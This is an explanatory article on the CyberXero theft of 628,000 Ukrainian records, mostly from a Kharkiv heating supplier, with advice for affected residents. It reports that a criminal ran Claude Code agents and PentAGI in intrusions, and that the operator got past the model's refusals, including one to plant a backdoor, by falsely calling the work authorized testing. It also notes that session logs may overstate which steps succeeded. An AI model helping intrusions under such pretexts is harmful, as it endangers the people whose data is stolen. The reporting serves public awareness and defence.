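# Ukrainian victims and consequences of the CyberXero data theft

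## How the theft was carried out and discovered

In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar reported that a criminal intruder had copied more than 628,000 records about Ukrainians from the systems of four organizations in Ukraine. Most of the records came from a company that heats homes in Kharkiv, the country's second-largest city. SOCRadar calls the intruder CyberXero and describes it as a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor that has been active since at least July 2026. The case drew wide attention because CyberXero had used Claude Code, an AI programming agent made by the American company Anthropic. Claude Code can run commands on a computer as well as write software.

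SOCRadar published its findings on 6 October, according to Ivan Dunaev's article *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* (Дунаев, 2026) on the Russian-language news site Glavpost. Broad coverage followed on 12 October, including a detailed account in The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026). Both articles relay SOCRadar's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. SOCRadar withholds the names of the four organizations, and Дунаев wrote on 13 October that neither the victims nor Ukraine's cyber agencies had commented publicly.

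A record is one entry in a stolen file or database. One person may have several records, and one record may cover a whole household, so the headline figure is not a count of people. Exfiltration means copying data from a victim's systems to the attacker's own. Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target's systems, such as which software runs on its internet-facing machines, and does not by itself mean that anyone broke in. SOCRadar confirmed exfiltration from four Ukrainian organizations. It also saw reconnaissance at seven energy and utility companies but no confirmed break-in, according to Дунаев's account of the findings.

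### What an initial access broker sells

SOCRadar classes CyberXero as an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into systems and sells access to other attackers. A broker may sell a working administrator's password or a hidden program that lets whoever controls it return to a server at will. The buyers then commit the more visible crime, often extortion. Kreza (2025), an analyst at the security company Darktrace, writes that ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, increasingly rely on dividing the work among brokers, suppliers of the software that loads malicious programs, and operators who take over once they are inside the system.

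An access broker who breaks into an organization may have no further plans for it, and what happens next depends on a buyer the victim cannot identify. The broker can also sell stolen data separately from access, so one intrusion may lead to sales to two sets of customers.

CyberXero seems to have intended to sell stolen data or access, but it is unclear how far it got. The Hacker News lists "monetization infrastructure" among the actor's machines, and Дунаев writes that the group was apparently preparing access for resale. He also reports that, as of 13 October, researchers had found no sign that anyone had sold or published the stolen data.

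### Two campaigns

CyberXero ran two operations at the same time. One was an automated, worldwide campaign against online shops and sites built on WordPress, a widely used program for publishing websites. Its victims were linked mainly by the software they used, and it exploited publicly known flaws to seek both access and payment data.

The Hacker News reports that a single automated run scanned 4,708 targets and confirmed access to the administration panels of 429 WordPress sites, about 9 percent. CyberXero then took 61 seconds to place 32 web shells, small files that let an intruder control a server remotely.

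CyberXero may not have stolen data from all 429 organizations, because the intruder may never have used most of the panel access. SOCRadar's report mentions a little over 40 organizations worldwide, by Дунаев's count. The confirmed break-ins outside Ukraine were in Poland, China and the Netherlands.

Automation makes such broad and indiscriminate attacks worth trying because each attempt costs so little. A separate case gives an idea of the sums. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) relays an investigation by the company Gambit Security into a thief who used AI agents to steal payment-card data from online shops. Gambit put the cost of attacking one company at between $3.13 and $79.31, a figure for the use of the tools that leaves out at least some of the thief's spending on servers and preparation. (That theft also involved some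 600,000 records, most of them belonging to American cardholders, and is easily confused with this one.)

SOCRadar, as quoted by The Hacker News, describes the other operation as "a curated, manual campaign against Ukrainian energy and critical infrastructure". The attackers chose their targets, studied them at length and worked on them by hand. The targets included the Kharkiv heating supplier, so the largest of the four thefts seems to have come from this slower operation.

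### What the AI did

CyberXero used AI in two places. On the main workstation, it ran Claude Code with 51 specialized agents, each a copy of the same model with its own instructions and a narrow job. According to The Hacker News, these jobs covered every stage of an intrusion, from scanning for targets and reconnaissance to the work that follows a break-in.

The second tool was PentAGI, an open-source program that anyone can install on their own server. It is meant for penetration testing, in which the owner of a system hires specialists to attack it and report its weaknesses. PentAGI uses an AI model to do much of that work. CyberXero had connected it to Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for security testers that criminals also use to control machines they have broken into.

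Tools like PentAGI are no longer rare. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (25 November 2026) describes daily internet scans for exposed copies of 15 such frameworks. The foundation, a nonprofit that looks for security problems online, says these frameworks can reduce the time and expertise an intrusion takes.

How much the AI contributed to the Ukrainian thefts is harder to establish than the coverage suggests. *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (Paganini, 2026) credits the agents with the theft in its title, but its summary describes them only as supporting the attacks. *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft* (Jungco, 2026) likewise describes CyberXero as using Claude Code "in attacks". This weaker wording is safer because SOCRadar calls the campaign against Ukrainian utilities manual, which leaves room for a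 good deal of AI help but rules out software emptying the heating supplier's database unattended. The speed of the WordPress campaign is weak evidence of AI involvement, since criminals were scanning thousands of sites by script long before language models existed. An AI agent plausibly saves a skilled person's time by reading the results, writing and repairing code, and suggesting what to try next.

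Дунаев reports that SOCRadar found the model had refused several instructions, including one to install a backdoor, a concealed way back into a system. The operator misrepresented the intrusions to the model as authorized security testing. The refusals may have slowed CyberXero, but they did not end the operation, which SOCRadar considered still active when it published its findings.

### The exposed directory

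SOCRadar learned all this because CyberXero carelessly left a directory open on one of its servers, where anyone with the address could list and download the files without a password. The directory held the live working files of the operator's Linux workstation. According to The Hacker News, these included AI session logs, agent settings, attack tools, reconnaissance results, scripts containing access tokens, and data taken from victims. The researchers used this material to reconstruct a network of eight linked machines.

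Other investigators made similar discoveries that autumn. The card thief Gambit investigated had also left his infrastructure open to the internet. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes another SOCRadar discovery, seven exposed servers that held AI chats and stolen passwords and were linked to partners of two ransomware gangs. Such discoveries give an unusually close view of how careless criminals use AI, but those who secure their servers leave no such record and may work quite differently.

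The directory is strong evidence of theft. The researchers found the data among the thief's working files, alongside the tools and the logs. This makes it much less likely that the thief was lying about having the data or passing off an old leak as a new one, as criminals sometimes do. Researchers can also use the logs to see what the operator asked the model for, in what order, and which requests it refused.

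The session logs are less reliable evidence of what succeeded, because a language model can report a failed step as finished. Each log entry therefore needs other evidence to support it, such as a stolen file or a check of the victim's systems. The logs also do not establish who CyberXero is. Дунаев describes a hacker group, while The Hacker News describes a "threat actor" with one primary workstation. CyberXero could be a single person.

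The biggest unknown is what happened to the data. Researchers had seen no sale by mid-October, but this is weak reassurance because the directory belonged to one workstation in a network of eight machines, and a copy sent to a buyer in a private chat would leave little or no trace there. Anyone who found the open directory's address before SOCRadar did could also have downloaded the same files. How long it stood open therefore matters almost as much to the people in the database as what CyberXero meant to do with the files.

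### Timeline

The theft itself falls somewhere before 6 October 2026, and probably after CyberXero's first known activity in July.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July, at the latest | CyberXero becomes active, by SOCRadar's assessment |
| 6 October | SOCRadar publishes its report |
| 12 October | The Hacker News, Paganini and Jungco cover it, as do the Ukrainian sites DOU and dev.ua |
| 13 October | Дунаев reports no public comment from the victims or Ukraine's cyber agencies, and no sign of a sale |

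### Anthropic's response

General searches for CyberXero on 6 December 2026 found no statement by Anthropic about the case. They did not target the company's own publications, so one may exist.

Anthropic had dealt with similar misuse shortly before. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that in each case it stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The period covered by the report overlaps with CyberXero's first known months, but this is not evidence that any of the case studies concerns the same actor.

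The CyberXero theft is easy to confuse with another operation, reported in The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). Anthropic described a group that used Claude to spy on Ukrainian government agencies and makers of military drones. Anthropic considers its identification of that group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an operation that the United States and Britain have linked to Russian intelligence. SOCRadar describes CyberXero as a for-profit broker whose stolen data included that of heating customers.

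A statement from Anthropic could help verify SOCRadar's account of the AI's role, as well as explain the safeguards. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so the company could compare any session records it still has, which would be independent of the criminal's own files, with the logs from the exposed directory.

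## Who was hit and how many people the records cover

About nine in ten of the stolen records came from the heating supplier in Kharkiv. Much less is public about the other three organizations. Дунаев itemizes only the heating supplier's part of SOCRadar's total, so the figure for the others in this table is the total minus that part.

| Organization | Sector | Records in the total | Kind of data | Way in |
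|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating supplier in Kharkiv | District heating | 564,073 | Subscribers' personal data, home addresses and personal account numbers | Manual exploitation after reconnaissance |
| The other three, together | Not in Дунаев's breakdown | About 64,000 | Records about Ukrainian individuals | Not in Дунаев's breakdown |

CyberXero also took 213,340 login entries from the heating supplier. Each entry had a date and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

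The Hacker News places the heating supplier in CyberXero's "manual exploitation" campaign. The term means only that a person directed the attack, so it doesn't establish how the intruder got in. The intruder might have used a flaw in the customer website or an employee's stolen password, and each would need a different fix.

SOCRadar could confirm thefts from four Ukrainian organizations. This is a minimum, as the operation was still running when the company published its findings.

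### Working out the total

SOCRadar puts the total at more than 628,000 records. Subtracting the heating supplier's 564,073 subscriber records leaves about 64,000 for the other three organizations. That is an average of about 21,000 each, but the actual split could be very uneven.

Together, the login entries and subscriber records come to 777,413, almost 150,000 more than the total of 628,000 for all four victims. That total must therefore exclude most of the login entries, and SOCRadar probably left out all of them. The Hacker News describes the 628,000 as records "tied to Ukrainian individuals", and the date and IP address in a login entry point to a person much less directly than a name and home address do.

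If SOCRadar left out all the login entries, CyberXero holds more than 841,000 entries in total. A later figure of 777,000 or 841,000 may therefore include the login file rather than indicate a new theft. If SOCRadar counted some login entries, the other three organizations lost fewer than 64,000 records combined, so 64,000 is best treated as a rough upper limit.

### Why records are not people

Press coverage often counts the records as people. The title of Дунаев's article refers to the data of "628 thousand Ukrainians", although he correctly writes of records in the text. Пушкар (2026) uses the same wording in the title of *Витік даних 628 тис. українців*, published on the Ukrainian site mignews.com.ua, and his summary mentions 564,000 subscribers of the Kharkiv heating network.

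A heating company bills each household under a personal account number, so a couple with two children may appear as a single record in one parent's name. The theft still exposes the address where all four live. Someone who owns three flats may have three records, while the tenants may have none. Companies also keep old accounts, and a database can list the same customer twice after a name change or a clerical mistake.

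The file probably names somewhat fewer than 564,073 different people, because of duplicates and owners with several homes. The number of people living at the listed addresses is probably much higher than that figure.

Kharkiv had about 1.4 million residents before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, or about 2.5 for each stolen record. That is close to the size of an ordinary household, so the file has roughly as many records as the pre-war city had households.

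The actual figure is unlikely to be exactly that, because some homes have their own boilers and the supplier may serve places outside the city limits. Many residents have left since 2022, and people displaced from elsewhere have moved in, so dividing the records by the pre-war population is a poor guide to how many people live at those addresses now. Still, given the comparison, the thief is unlikely to have copied only a small part of the customer base. A Kharkiv household with central heating has good reason to assume that its details are in the file, even if it moved away during the war.

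The heating supplier could resolve much of this uncertainty by counting the distinct account numbers in its database and separating active accounts from closed ones.

The login entries are an even poorer guide to the number of people. A customer who checks a bill online once a month produces twelve entries a year, so fewer than 18,000 such customers would generate the whole file in a year. The file could also record single visits by many more people. Дунаев does not specify whether the entries record customers, employees or both.

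The four organizations' records may overlap as well. A Kharkiv resident who was also a customer of one of the other three would appear in two of the stolen files. Estimating how often that happened would require knowing what those three organizations do and where they operate.

CyberXero copied more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organizations, and about 90 percent of the records describe subscribers of one heating supplier. The number of people affected is unknown, but it could well exceed a million if it includes everyone who lives, or lived until recently, at the listed addresses.

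### Whether an online shop was among the four

CyberXero's worldwide campaign targeted online shops as well as WordPress sites, so one of the three lesser-known victims could be a shop, though Дунаев does not identify any of them as one. Whether one is a shop matters to its customers because the campaign partly targeted payment data, and a shop's records may include orders and payment details that a heating company's subscriber list lacks.

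The Hacker News places the heating supplier in the manual campaign against utilities, so its data cannot have been stolen through WordPress. The other three Ukrainian victims could belong to either that campaign or the global one, which takes over WordPress sites. The article is easy to misread because it attributes all four thefts to "the campaign" in the paragraph after it describes the WordPress takeovers.

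### What the worldwide figures count

The figures for the WordPress campaign count websites and web shells around the world. They do not belong in a tally of Ukrainian victims.

| Group | Number | What CyberXero did |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian organizations robbed | 4 | Copied data out |
| Ukrainian energy and utility companies scouted | 7 | Gathered information, with no confirmed break-in |
| Targets scanned in one worldwide run | 4,708 | Checked for ways in |
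| WordPress administration panels reached in that run | 429 | Gained an administrator's access |
| Web shells placed after that run | 32 | Left hidden pages for remote control |

The last three rows describe successive stages of one automated run. CyberXero placed about one web shell for every thirteen panels it reached. The shells may be on fewer than 32 websites, since an intruder can leave several on the same server. Sites without a shell may still have been at risk, because someone with administrator access can usually create accounts and change pages, and can often read customers' orders on a shop's website.

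The run is also a poor measure of the whole campaign, because CyberXero may have made other runs and some targets may have appeared in more than one. The total of 429 sites is not limited to Ukraine, though some may be Ukrainian and one might belong to one of the four organizations whose data was stolen.

Site owners can check for the flaws that CyberXero used. The Hacker News lists wp2shell, the name for a pair of WordPress flaws (CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137), and a flaw in Support Board, a customer-support plugin for WordPress (CVE-2026-4815). The Support Board flaw allows SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into text that a website passes to its database. The attacker may then be able to read or change data that visitors shouldn't be able to reach.

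Any criminal who read about these flaws could exploit them. The Hacker News was already reporting growing exploitation of wp2shell in July, the month of CyberXero's first known activity. A site owner who finds a break-in through wp2shell therefore has little reason to blame CyberXero in particular.

The break-ins also had victims in Poland, China and the Netherlands. If Дунаев's worldwide count of more than 40 organizations includes the four that CyberXero stole data from in Ukraine and the seven it scouted, about 30 remain. He does not break these down by country or say how many were broken into, so "40 victims" would be an overstatement.

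Paganini writes in his summary that the stolen records include "sensitive data from energy infrastructure". This is defensible if he means the heating supplier, which provides energy to homes. But readers who also know about the scouting of power companies could easily think that CyberXero stole data from those companies too.

### Naming the victims

SOCRadar withholds the names but describes some of the organizations. Дунаев writes that the scouted companies include the national power grid operator and the country's largest private energy group, and that some Ukrainian publications link these descriptions to Ukrenergo and DTEK. Neither company had confirmed this by 13 October.

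Ukrenergo runs Ukraine's national grid, so the press's inference from that description is probably correct. Even if both identifications are right, they are evidence only that CyberXero scouted Ukrenergo and DTEK, not that either company lost customer data.

There are good reasons for a security company to withhold victims' names at first. CyberXero was still active in October, and other criminals could have used a published name to find a way in that might still work, which is a serious risk for a company that heats homes in wartime. Naming a victim also helps the thief sell the data, because buyers can be more confident that it is genuine. SOCRadar was also working from an intruder's files, which can give a false impression of whose system the data came from, so it could have named the wrong company.

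The main reason to name the hacked organizations is that people whose details were stolen cannot watch for fraud if they do not know about the theft. Withholding the names can also hurt organizations that lost nothing, since customers who hear only that "a Ukrainian company" was robbed may suspect the wrong one. Outsiders also cannot ask an unnamed company whether SOCRadar's count is right or whether it has fixed the security flaw.

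Anonymity does little to protect the heating supplier, because few companies can have more than half a million heating subscribers in a single city, and a Kharkiv resident can find the likely name on a heating bill. The description has probably helped criminals nearly as much as the name would have. It is also a useful warning to residents, but only those who follow the news will have seen it.

The customers of the other three organizations are worse off in this respect. Дунаев lists customers of utility and energy companies who use online accounts among the people the theft concerns, but this general advice does not identify the three organizations. Without a name, a city or even a sector, the people behind those roughly 64,000 records cannot tell that the warning is meant for them. Naming an organization should become less dangerous once it has repaired its systems, but its customers need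 to know about the theft for as long as the stolen details remain accurate.

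## What the stolen data allow and how residents can protect themselves

Criminals can use most of the data CyberXero took from the heating supplier to make a lie more convincing or to find a particular person, but it is of little use for breaking into anything. Residents cannot get the data back, but they can take steps against both kinds of misuse. Unlike a stolen password, which its owner can change, a home address stays correct until the family moves.

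The "personal data" that Дунаев lists among the stolen subscriber fields must include names, because SOCRadar warns about names combined with addresses. It may also include phone numbers, email addresses or dates of birth. Phone numbers would matter most, because fraudsters could use them to call thousands of households. Without them, a buyer would have to match the names and addresses against another leaked database, perhaps from a shop or a delivery company. That takes extra work and doesn't find every number.

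| Stolen detail | What it allows | What reduces the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Very little alone, but it lets someone look a person up in the file | Treat a caller who knows the name as a stranger |
| Home address | Letters, visits and forged bills; with a name, finding where someone lives | Do not tell strangers who lives there or who is at home |
| Personal account number | Posing as the supplier, or posing to the supplier as the customer | Call the supplier on the number from an old bill |
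| Login dates and IP addresses | At most, a rough idea of when and where someone used the website | Update the home router and switch off remote administration |
| Password, if the intruder reached it | Entering the heating account and any other account with the same password | Change it everywhere, with a different one for each site |
| Data from the other three organizations | Unknown, because the fields are not public | Turn on bank alerts and check statements |

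A personal account number can help a criminal impersonate a customer. Nobody can withdraw money with it, because it is not a bank account number. If the company's staff identify callers by name, address and account number, a thief could call, ask what a household owes and have its bills sent to a different email address. Customers who stop receiving bills should ask which contact details the company has for them.

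The login file is of limited use to attackers because an IP address usually reveals only the internet provider and a rough location, often no more precise than a city. Normally, only the provider can match the address to a customer. Many home connections get a new IP address from time to time, and mobile operators often use one address for many phones.

Дунаев does not say whether each login entry included the customer's account number. If so, someone with the file could see when a household last checked its bill and roughly where from. Logins from Kharkiv followed by several from Poland would suggest that the family had left and that the home might be empty.

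Even this would be weak evidence of whether someone is at home. People who have fled may still log in to pay for their heating. Someone in Kharkiv may appear to be abroad if they use a VPN, which routes internet traffic through another location. A pensioner who pays at a bank counter would not appear in the login file.

### How a call about a heating debt works

Suppose a woman in Kharkiv gets a call in January from a man who says he works in the heating company's debt department. He greets her by name and reads out her address and account number. He says she owes 3,200 hryvnias and that the company will disconnect her flat in the morning unless she pays by card during the call.

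The resident has some reason to believe the caller. The company's staff may ask for her account number when she calls them, so she associates it with genuine business, and few people outside her household would normally know it. Before the theft, a caller who could recite it along with her address probably had her customer record in front of him. Now anyone with a copy of the stolen file could recite both, so knowing them is no longer evidence that the caller works for the company.

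The debt also sounds plausible because heating bills are high in winter and few people remember their exact balance. If a payment website shows the balance to anyone who enters an account number, the caller can quote the right sum. The threat is frightening in a city where Russian attacks have already interrupted the heating, and the deadline discourages her from asking a relative for advice.

The caller then asks for her card number and the code that her bank has just texted her. Banks use these codes to check that the cardholder approves a payment, so the code would let the caller complete a payment he has started. A real heating company doesn't need the code, because customers can pay a debt without reading anything out to an employee. Дунаев first advises residents never to give a caller card details or codes, even if the caller knows their address and account number.

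His second recommendation is to hang up and call the number on an official bill. A fraudster can fake caller ID so that the company's real number appears on her screen, but this does not let him answer calls to that number. When she dials it, she reaches an employee who can open her account and check the debt. She does not have to judge whether the caller sounded honest, and if he was genuine, she has lost only a few minutes.

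On some landlines, a caller who stays on the line can keep the connection open after the other person hangs up, so calling back from a different phone is safer. Дунаев recommends taking the number from the official bill or the supplier's website. The bill is the better choice, because anyone who takes over the website can change the number on it.

*Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how pro-Russian hackers replaced the homepage of Kyiv's electricity distributor with a propaganda image. Customers could see that something was wrong, but they might not notice if a fraudster with the same access changed only the phone number.

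It is also safer to take the company's phone number from an old bill that the household paid without trouble, such as one from last winter, than from a new one. A criminal who has a name, address and account number can make a convincing bill with his own phone number and bank details, and send it by post or email.

### Who might make such calls

Дунаев writes that fraudsters most often use databases like this one to call people while posing as the heating or gas company. He gives no figures, and searches on 6 December 2026 found no Ukrainian police or bank statistics on utility-debt fraud, so it is impossible to say how many residents already receive such calls or what share of them lose money.

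Cimpanu (2026), in *Ukraine's top prosecutor resigns amid scam call center scandal*, describes a different kind of telephone fraud, in which call centers lured Ukrainians and foreigners into fake investments. Police closed 94 call centers in August 2026. The number of centers had apparently grown to 500 earlier in the year. He also cites a report by the news outlet Ukrainska Pravda, based on law enforcement sources, that more than 100 of the centers were each paying $7,000 a month in bribes for protection from prosecution.

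Investment fraud is a poor guide to how common heating-debt calls are, because it usually aims for large sums from a few people, while a false heating bill has to be small enough to be believable. Still, the call centers already have staff and telephone equipment, so they could switch to a new story at little cost.

The file could interest them because a fraud that almost everyone recognizes can still be profitable if the list is long enough. If a call center reached every household in the file and took $50 from one in a thousand, it would collect about $28,000, enough to pay the reported bribe for four months. This rough estimate uses an invented success rate and ignores the cost of the calls, which could be considerable.

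Fraudsters can use the same details in text messages and emails. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Хакери атакують держустанови через фейкові листи від ДТЕК* reports a warning from CERT-UA, Ukraine's national cyber incident response team, that a group had sent malicious emails to state institutions in the name of the energy company DTEK Energo. Those emails have no known link to the CyberXero data. A similar email to a household would be more convincing if it included the household's real account number.

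Residents can therefore treat messages about heating debts much like the calls. Дунаев advises them not to follow links in texts or messaging apps, and to pay only through their bank, the official online account or a cash desk. He also warns that criminals can use AI to imitate people they know in voice and video calls. A correct address could make a fake relative more believable, although nothing in the published list of stolen fields would help to copy a voice. Families can prepare by agreeing on a question that only they can answer.

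Anyone who has already lost money should first call the bank, using the number on the back of the card, and have the card blocked. Calling immediately matters because the bank may still be able to stop further payments. Dunaev advises then reporting the fraud to Ukraine's cyber police through their website or by calling 102. This is worth doing even if the money is gone. If the caller quoted a heating account number, the resident should mention it, because it could help investigators connect the fraud with the stolen file.

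### Why a new password helps and an address is different

The published list of stolen fields does not include passwords, but Дунаев advises people who have an online account with a utility to change theirs. This is sensible because an intruder who copied hundreds of thousands of customer records may also have been able to reach the stored passwords. Well-designed websites store passwords only in scrambled form, but a thief can scramble millions of likely guesses in the same way and look for matches, so short and common passwords offer little protection.

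Changing a password makes the stolen copy useless on that website, but the copy still works on any other site where the customer used the same password. Criminals routinely try stolen passwords on other services, which is why Дунаев stresses passwords that people use for both a utility and their email or bank. The email password is the most urgent to change, because someone who can read a person's email can often reset the passwords for their other accounts.

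The new heating password should also be unique. If the intruder still has access to the supplier's website, he may be able to capture the password as the customer enters it, but a unique password limits the damage to the heating account. Changing it again is worthwhile if the supplier announces that it has secured its systems.

Nobody can replace an address in this way. Moving would make the entry out of date, but few people would move to escape scam calls. Most addresses were never secret, since neighbors, couriers and old friends know them. The theft matters because it lets a stranger look up any of several hundred thousand people by name, without leaving home or asking anyone who might become suspicious.

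Account numbers are easier to replace, since the supplier could issue new ones. Residents could then recognize a fraudulent caller who quoted an old number. But the company would have to contact every customer about their account, and fraudsters could easily imitate that message. Banks and payment services might also take months to update their records. For most residents, it is simpler to stop treating the number as proof that a caller is genuine.

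### The risk of being found

According to Дунаев, SOCRadar also warned that the names and addresses from Kharkiv create risks for particular people beyond financial loss. This concern is more serious in Kharkiv than in most cities because it is about 30 kilometers from the Russian border and Russia has attacked it throughout the full-scale war.

The published list of fields contains nothing about customers' jobs, so the file probably does not show which of them are soldiers, officials or activists. It is more dangerous if the person using it already has a list of names. A Russian intelligence officer with the names of soldiers from a Ukrainian brigade could search the file for their home addresses, or for relatives with the same surname.

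Such a search would produce many mistakes. Thousands of people in a city of Kharkiv's size share common surnames, and a name alone may match several households. A soldier who rents a flat, or whose mother pays the heating bill, may not be listed under his own name. Dates of birth would make matches much more reliable, but it is not publicly known whether the file includes them.

Someone who found the right address could threaten a soldier's parents or send a stranger to an activist's door. A criminal could tell a soldier's wife that her husband had been wounded and demand money for his treatment, using the address to sound official. If Russian forces ever occupied the city, the file could help them find people they wanted to detain. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the Kharkiv file in any of these ways.

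Russia's interest in the people most at risk is better documented. The Hacker News reports that Ukraine's security service has warned of a long campaign by Russian intelligence to break into messaging accounts. The targets included officials, military personnel, politicians and activists, and one aim was to steal their personal data. The attackers sent text messages that seemed to come from the messaging service's support bot and asked for login details.

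In a more specific case from Anthropic's September report, hackers the company associates with Midnight Blizzard got into victims' WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and copied their messages, according to h.ua's *Anthropic* (2026). Hackers had shown this interest in personal information before. *Russia's Cyber Tactics H1 2023* (2023), by Ukraine's cyber defense agency, SSSCIP, describes Russian military hackers trying to extract data from law enforcement units.

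In these cases, the hackers targeted accounts or institutions that were valuable in themselves. None of the three reports describes Russia using a utility's customer list to find someone. They support the view that Russian intelligence would find such a list useful, but they do not show that it has one or has acted on it.

In the closest example of stolen Ukrainian data being used in Russia, a hacker group called "НЮАНС" ("Nuance") said it had broken into Ukraine's state tax system and obtained data on valuable real estate owned by officials and members of the security services. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported the claim in July 2026 in *Хакеры получили данные об элитной недвижимости украинских чиновников* (2026).

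That claim comes from the hackers and reached the public through a state news agency with an interest in embarrassing Ukrainian officials, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is true, the stolen data were used for propaganda rather than to hunt people down, and the hackers already had property data on some prominent people from a source other than the heating company. The Kharkiv file might then add little about those officials but a good deal about people journalists would be unlikely to investigate, such as a sergeant's parents.

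A theft in Lithuania earlier in 2026 raised a similar fear. It involved about 600,000 records, roughly one for every five residents, and officials worried that Russia would use the addresses.

Lithuania is a NATO member at peace. If its officials thought a list of addresses could help Russia, their reasoning applies more strongly to Kharkiv, which is under regular attack and where many families have someone in the army. But their fear is a judgment about what Russia might do, and is not evidence that Russia has used either set of records.

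Residents cannot remove their address from the stolen file, but they can make it harder to learn who lives there. A public photograph of a son in uniform, posted under the family's surname, may provide the information that the heating file lacks. Relatives of soldiers can restrict who can see such posts and refuse to tell callers where a family member serves or when he will be home. Restricting a post does not remove copies that others may already have saved.

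Messaging accounts deserve particular care because they can reveal a person's work and movements. WhatsApp and similar apps let users set an extra PIN and see which other devices are connected to the account. If a "support bot" asks for a login code, the user has reason to suspect an attack, whatever personal details the message contains.

Residents who receive a direct threat should keep the message or write down the number, and call the police on 102. Soldiers and officials should also inform their unit or employer, who may know whether colleagues have received similar threats. For most heating customers in Kharkiv, fraud is more likely than being personally targeted, since fraudsters only want their money.

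### Evidence of misuse so far

SOCRadar had seen no sale or publication of the database by 13 October 2026. Дунаев expects the risk of targeted scam calls to rise if it goes on sale or becomes public. General news searches for CyberXero on 6 December found nothing dated after his article, but they could easily have missed an offer on a criminal forum.

Misuse would also be hard to recognize. A resident who gets a call about a heating debt cannot tell where the caller found the address, and may never have heard of CyberXero. The police may record the case as ordinary telephone fraud. Some of the same names and addresses have probably leaked from other companies before, so even a caller who knows a resident's details is weak evidence that this file is circulating.

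Account numbers would be stronger evidence because far fewer databases contain them. If many residents reported callers who knew their heating account numbers, the stolen file would be a likely source, although the numbers could also have come from a dishonest employee or a payment company's database. The supplier could check a sample offered for sale against its own records.

Residents could mistake data from other attacks for data CyberXero stole. Antoniuk wrote on 2 December that the Kyiv electricity distributor had not said whether the attack on its website had compromised customer data. The hackers behind that attack, a pro-Russian alliance called Matryoshka 424, have a history of publishing data they say they stole. If records of Kyiv electricity customers appear online, that attack would be a more obvious source to check than CyberXero's theft in Kharkiv.

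A sale could also attract fraudsters who don't have the stolen data. They might set up a website that offers to check whether a resident is in the Kharkiv file, then collect the names, addresses and phone numbers that people enter. Kharkiv's heating customers don't need to check, because their household is probably in the file.

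## What the scouting of energy companies means for heat and power

There is no public evidence that CyberXero interrupted heat or electricity anywhere in Ukraine, or that it had the access needed to do so. Its reconnaissance at seven energy and utility companies is still concerning, because some buyers of access may care more about a power grid than about money.

### The seven scouted companies

The Ukrainian press has named Ukrenergo and DTEK as two of the seven energy companies, though neither had confirmed this by 13 October 2026. If the reports are right, CyberXero was studying the company that runs the high-voltage network and a group that generates electricity and delivers it to homes. The names of the other five are not public.

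The Hacker News describes the work on Ukrainian utilities as "deep reconnaissance", but neither it nor Дунаев lists what CyberXero collected about each company. Attackers at this stage usually want to know which of a company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software those machines run, and where employees log in from home. They also look for employees' email addresses and for passwords from earlier leaks.

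The lack of a confirmed break-in does not rule one out, because SOCRadar worked from the intruder's files and only the utilities can check their own login records. Those records may not survive a destructive attack. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes an attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 that did so much damage that investigators could not recover complete logs from any of the compromised devices.

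*Russian-aligned spies upgrade malware used in attacks on Ukrainian transport, energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a different case, in which the Slovak security company ESET detected a spying program called MatchBoil at a Ukrainian energy-sector company in June 2026. MatchBoil collects information about the infected computer, can download more malicious software, and can remain on the machine. An intruder with this access can study a network from within, whereas the evidence so far suggests that CyberXero had seen the seven companies only from outside.

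The five companies that drew less attention may be the easier targets. ZN.ua's *Енергетичні компанії зіткнулися з хвилею кібератак за допомогою ШІ*, an article on AI-assisted attacks against energy companies, reports that small firms with old equipment and weak protection face the greatest risk. A national grid operator probably has security staff on duty at all hours, but a small town's utility may not be able to afford them.

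### From a website to a boiler

An intruder who gets into one of a utility's computer systems does not automatically control the others. The computers that run physical equipment such as boilers, pumps and switches are called operational technology. At a heating company, they regulate the temperature of the water, keep it moving through the pipes, and show control-room staff the pressure.

| System | What an intruder could do there | What the intruder would still need to go further |
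|---|---|---|
| Website and online customer accounts | Change pages, capture passwords | A connection from the website to the customer database, or a password that works there |
| Billing database | Copy, alter or delete customer records | A foothold on an office computer, then a route and a login to the control network |
| Operational technology | Change temperatures, stop pumps, open switches | Knowledge of the equipment, and enough time before staff take over by hand |

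A heating company's website may run on a hosting company's server that has no link to the utility's offices. An intruder who takes over such a site can't use it to reach the office computers. But if the site shows customers their bills, it needs some connection to billing data, and a flaw in the site may let the intruder copy all of that data without controlling an office computer.

Reaching the pumps is a separate task that starts with getting into the office network, perhaps with an employee's password or an infected email attachment. The intruder then has to find a machine that can also reach the control network, such as the laptop an engineer uses to check pumps from home, and steal the login for it. A careful company allows few such connections and watches them closely. Once inside the control network, the intruder has to work out which controller runs which pump, and staff can switch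 many kinds of equipment to manual operation.

Some attackers can skip most of this. At every site in the Polish attack, CERT Polska found a device that was both the firewall and the entry point for remote users. Its login page was open to the internet, and its accounts required only a password. Anyone with a working password could therefore get in without first going through a website, a billing database or an office computer. Some of the devices had also had known security flaws for long periods.

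Reconnaissance can matter even when it finds only a login page, because that page may belong to a remote-access device at a substation and be the last barrier before the equipment. If it belongs to a customer website, the worst likely result is stolen data.

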